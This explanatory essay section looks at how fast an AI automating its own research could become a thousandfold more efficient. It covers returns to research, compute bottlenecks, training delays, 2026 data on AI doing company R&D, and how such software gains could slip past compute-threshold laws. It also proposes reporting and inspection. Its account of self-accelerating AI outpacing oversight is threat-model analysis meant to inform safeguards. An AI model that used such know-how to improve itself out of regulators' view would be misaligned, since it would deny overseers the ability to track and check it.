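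## How quickly an AI could collect the gains

The argument's fifth premise is that the gains arrive quickly. Governments and rival companies would have time to adapt if an AI took twenty years to become a thousand times more efficient, but most would barely have time to notice if it took six months. The speed depends mainly on two opposing forces. Each improvement gives the AI more capacity to look for the next one, but the AI finds the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work to find.

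### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

Forethought illustrates these forces with a toy model. A computer can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the researcher's software. After two months, the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If the work grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. In the model, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though a real machine would reach its limits first.

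The return to research, *r*, combines both forces in one number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. On fixed hardware, twice as many copies of the AI are available to do that work, so

duration of a doubling ÷ duration of the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

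Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings. The table shows how long that gain would take if the first doubling took one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings | Months if extra copies help less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 17,900 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | 15 |
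| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The formula assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the speed of research. In Forethought's August 2025 paper, doubling the number of copies makes research only about 1.23 times as fast. For *r* to stay the same, the difficulty of finding new ideas must also rise more slowly. These two changes shrink the exponent to 0.3 × (1/*r* − 1). The last column uses this version, in which *r* matters much less. At *r* = 0.4, the thousandfold gain takes about five years instead of 1,500.

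Progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing. With an *r* of 0.7 and the simple formula, the first five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. The August paper assumes that software currently doubles every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as twice as many copies. It then supposes that a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected such a change to speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. For software alone, Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, so the first doubling takes between three days and six weeks, with a median of 11 days. Forethought acknowledges that this may be too fast, because weaker AIs would already have found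 the easiest improvements.

Forethought ran its model many times with values drawn from its ranges. In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress (which Forethought equates with a thousandfold increase in effective compute) within one year. In 41%, this took four months or less. These percentages result from combining the model's assumptions, and Forethought warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

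### The data behind the return to research

Forethought's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so it includes both outcomes. The best evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition programs. Each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning by trial and error and 3.5 for SAT solvers.

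Forethought starts from the figure of 1.4 and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop methods for ever larger machines | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting figure only because large corrections happen to cancel out. Most of these corrections are judgements, and changing one can move *r* across 1. For example, *r* would be below 1 without the first correction, which doubles the estimate.

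That adjustment matters because a company can use better training methods to make a model that needs less computing power or one that is more capable. Counting only gains that reduce the computing power needed to run an AI, Forethought puts *r* at 1 to 2. But this figure leaves out the main estimate's deductions for fixed hardware. Applying just the two deductions in the middle of the table would reduce it to between 0.4 and 0.8. The progress of an AI that used its gains only to run more copies of itself would then probably slow down. For its progress to accelerate, the AI would also have to become a better researcher.

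Newer estimates are similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three uncertainty intervals extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The paper's 22 authors include the two people who wrote Forethought's original analysis of *r*, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic staff, so its conclusions are not independent of the earlier work or of those companies.

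Chan and colleagues also give an example that starts at today's pace. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. After about 18 months, progress would be ten times as fast and the total gain would be about a thousandfold. But the example assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which would require researchers to help one another more than they get in one another's way. With Forethought's figure of 1.23 and the same *r*, the thousandfold gain would take about three years. The example also ignores shortages of computing power and data.

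All of these estimates come from a period when hardware was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have come from larger machines, particularly as some methods work best at scale. They also note that the number of people publishing papers is a poor measure of research effort. These errors could make the estimates of *r* too high or too low, but the growth of hardware biases them upwards.

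The return to research must also fall eventually, since no program can improve forever. In Forethought's model, it falls steadily to zero as the software approaches its limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, an *r* of 1.2 drops to 1 after a roughly 70-fold gain. Progress would then start to slow before the AI reached a 1,000-fold gain.

### Experiments on a fixed machine

An AI that made itself a thousand times more efficient could have a thousand times as many researchers, but they would still share the same chips for their experiments. How much they could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by planning better or choosing tests more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful work.

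Suppose thinking and experiments count equally at first, and the amount of thinking then rises a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Research becomes about 266 times as fast with a σ of 2, and about 32 times as fast with a σ of 1. With a σ of 0.5 it does not quite double in speed, and no amount of thinking would make it more than twice as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the changes suggest how well staff and chips can replace each other. The simplest calculation gave a σ of 2.58. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, the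 estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

The data cannot settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and they include many guesses about wages and chips. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio never changed, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

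Forethought answers the objection by arguing that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher could test ideas at that scale. This lets researchers run more experiments of a fixed size. But Whitfill and Wu note that better methods don't increase the number of experiments near the size of the best model, because the best model grows more powerful too.

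An AI could also rely on smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A company that can do this reliably can run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one, but it gains this benefit only once. To keep accelerating, an AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Forethought suggests that an AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, end failing experiments early, and concentrate on scaffolding and other work that needs little computing power.

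AI researchers interviewed for another forecast thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests people can adapt to running fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a thousand times as many researchers shared the same machine. Forethought assumes a σ of 1 in its simulation. If the true value is far lower, the simulation's fast outcomes are much less likely.

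### Training, testing and data

Many improvements don't help an AI until it has trained a successor, and training a leading model can take three months or more. If each successor brings a tenfold gain, three generations bring a 1,000-fold gain but take at least nine months to train, however quickly the AI thinks of new methods.

An AI could shorten the runs by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. Suppose it finds a tenfold improvement before every run and splits it evenly, so that each successor gets 3.2 times the effective compute and training takes 3.2 times less time. If runs took three months before the improvements, the first now takes about four weeks, the second nine days and the third less than three days. Six runs take about six weeks in total and raise effective compute a thousandfold. But the AI has to find six tenfold improvements instead of three, for a total efficiency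 gain of a millionfold.

Forethought tested a version of its model in which training runs have to take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, because the model assumes that the AI can use part of its gains to shorten training runs. This is easier if the limit is many orders of magnitude away. Chan and colleagues add that a company can improve an existing model through further post-training, without training a new one from scratch, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

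Testing causes similar delays. By Amdahl's law, the time an AI spends waiting for test results limits how much it can speed up its research by thinking faster. It can run several tests at once, but on a fixed machine they compete for the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of the work that take little time and compute to check. An AI can time a faster kernel in seconds, but testing a new architecture requires training a model. This could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the neglected parts hold it back.

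Tasks that AI cannot do at all would hold it back in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that depend on one another. In this model, better technology lets the AI do more research with the same computing power and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do some tasks, making the AI more efficient without making it more capable soon stops helping. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those would slow progress.

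New methods may also lack training data. By one projection, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly works this way too, since an agent can measure whether a change makes training faster. Biology is harder because answers often require slow and expensive laboratory work.

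An AI could therefore accelerate its own research without improving as quickly at everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. This would be less dangerous than a broad acceleration if it left the AI no better at dealing with people or planning in unfamiliar situations. But it could still bring dangerous abilities, because breaking into computers is also a programming task whose success is easy to check.

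### The pace of AI research in 2026

AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August, with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures are self-reported and measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research has become.

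Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the return to research, *b* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and *c* is the number of points a model gains when its training becomes more efficient by a factor of about 2.7.

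They set *a* to 1 because training efficiency and the resources for research have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, *c* is about 6.5, so the condition holds if *b* is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

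The best available figure is lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Gains for individual workers also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because part of research is waiting for experiments.

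The threshold is uncertain too. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research resources still triple, *a* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be enough. But resources have probably grown faster than that recently, given OpenAI's hundredfold increase, which would raise the threshold again. METR's figures fall short in either case.

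Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Nobody has measured this directly. A controlled experiment that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one would be much better evidence than surveys.

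Forecasters consider either outcome possible. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, because an AI could do this without being any faster than people.

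### How much warning there would be

A company that wants a thousand times as much computing power has to buy chips, build data centres and find electricity for them. Outsiders can count many of these purchases and estimate what the machines can do. But a company may only have to change its code to make its existing machines a thousand times as useful. Outsiders would see better or cheaper models once the company released them, but companies use new systems for their own research first.

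Better training methods weaken rules based on training computation. Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods improve threefold each year, after two years a company can reach the same ability with about 10²⁵ FLOP and no longer has to comply. After a thousandfold gain, 10²³ FLOP is enough. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many weaker models trained with older methods. The law would still apply to a company that used its gains to train a more powerful model with the same amount of computation, but regulators couldn't tell from that amount how much more powerful the model was.

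Forethought still considers such rules a useful start, but wants companies to measure their software progress as well and share the results with trusted outsiders. It also suggests that companies agree not to exceed a maximum pace, such as five times the recent rate, without strong security and outside oversight. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or fail to specify what to report. They propose reports on how much research AI does, how quickly training becomes more efficient, and how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies to check the figures.

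Reports would have to be frequent. Suppose a company reports its total software gain every three months, and its first doubling takes one month. By the simple formula, the gain in the first report would be about 11-fold if *r* is 1.2 and about 5-fold if it is 0.7. Published estimates of a single year's progress differ by more than these two figures do, so a regulator could not easily tell which case applied. By the second report, the gain would be about 600-fold if *r* is 1.2 and about 14-fold if it is 0.7.
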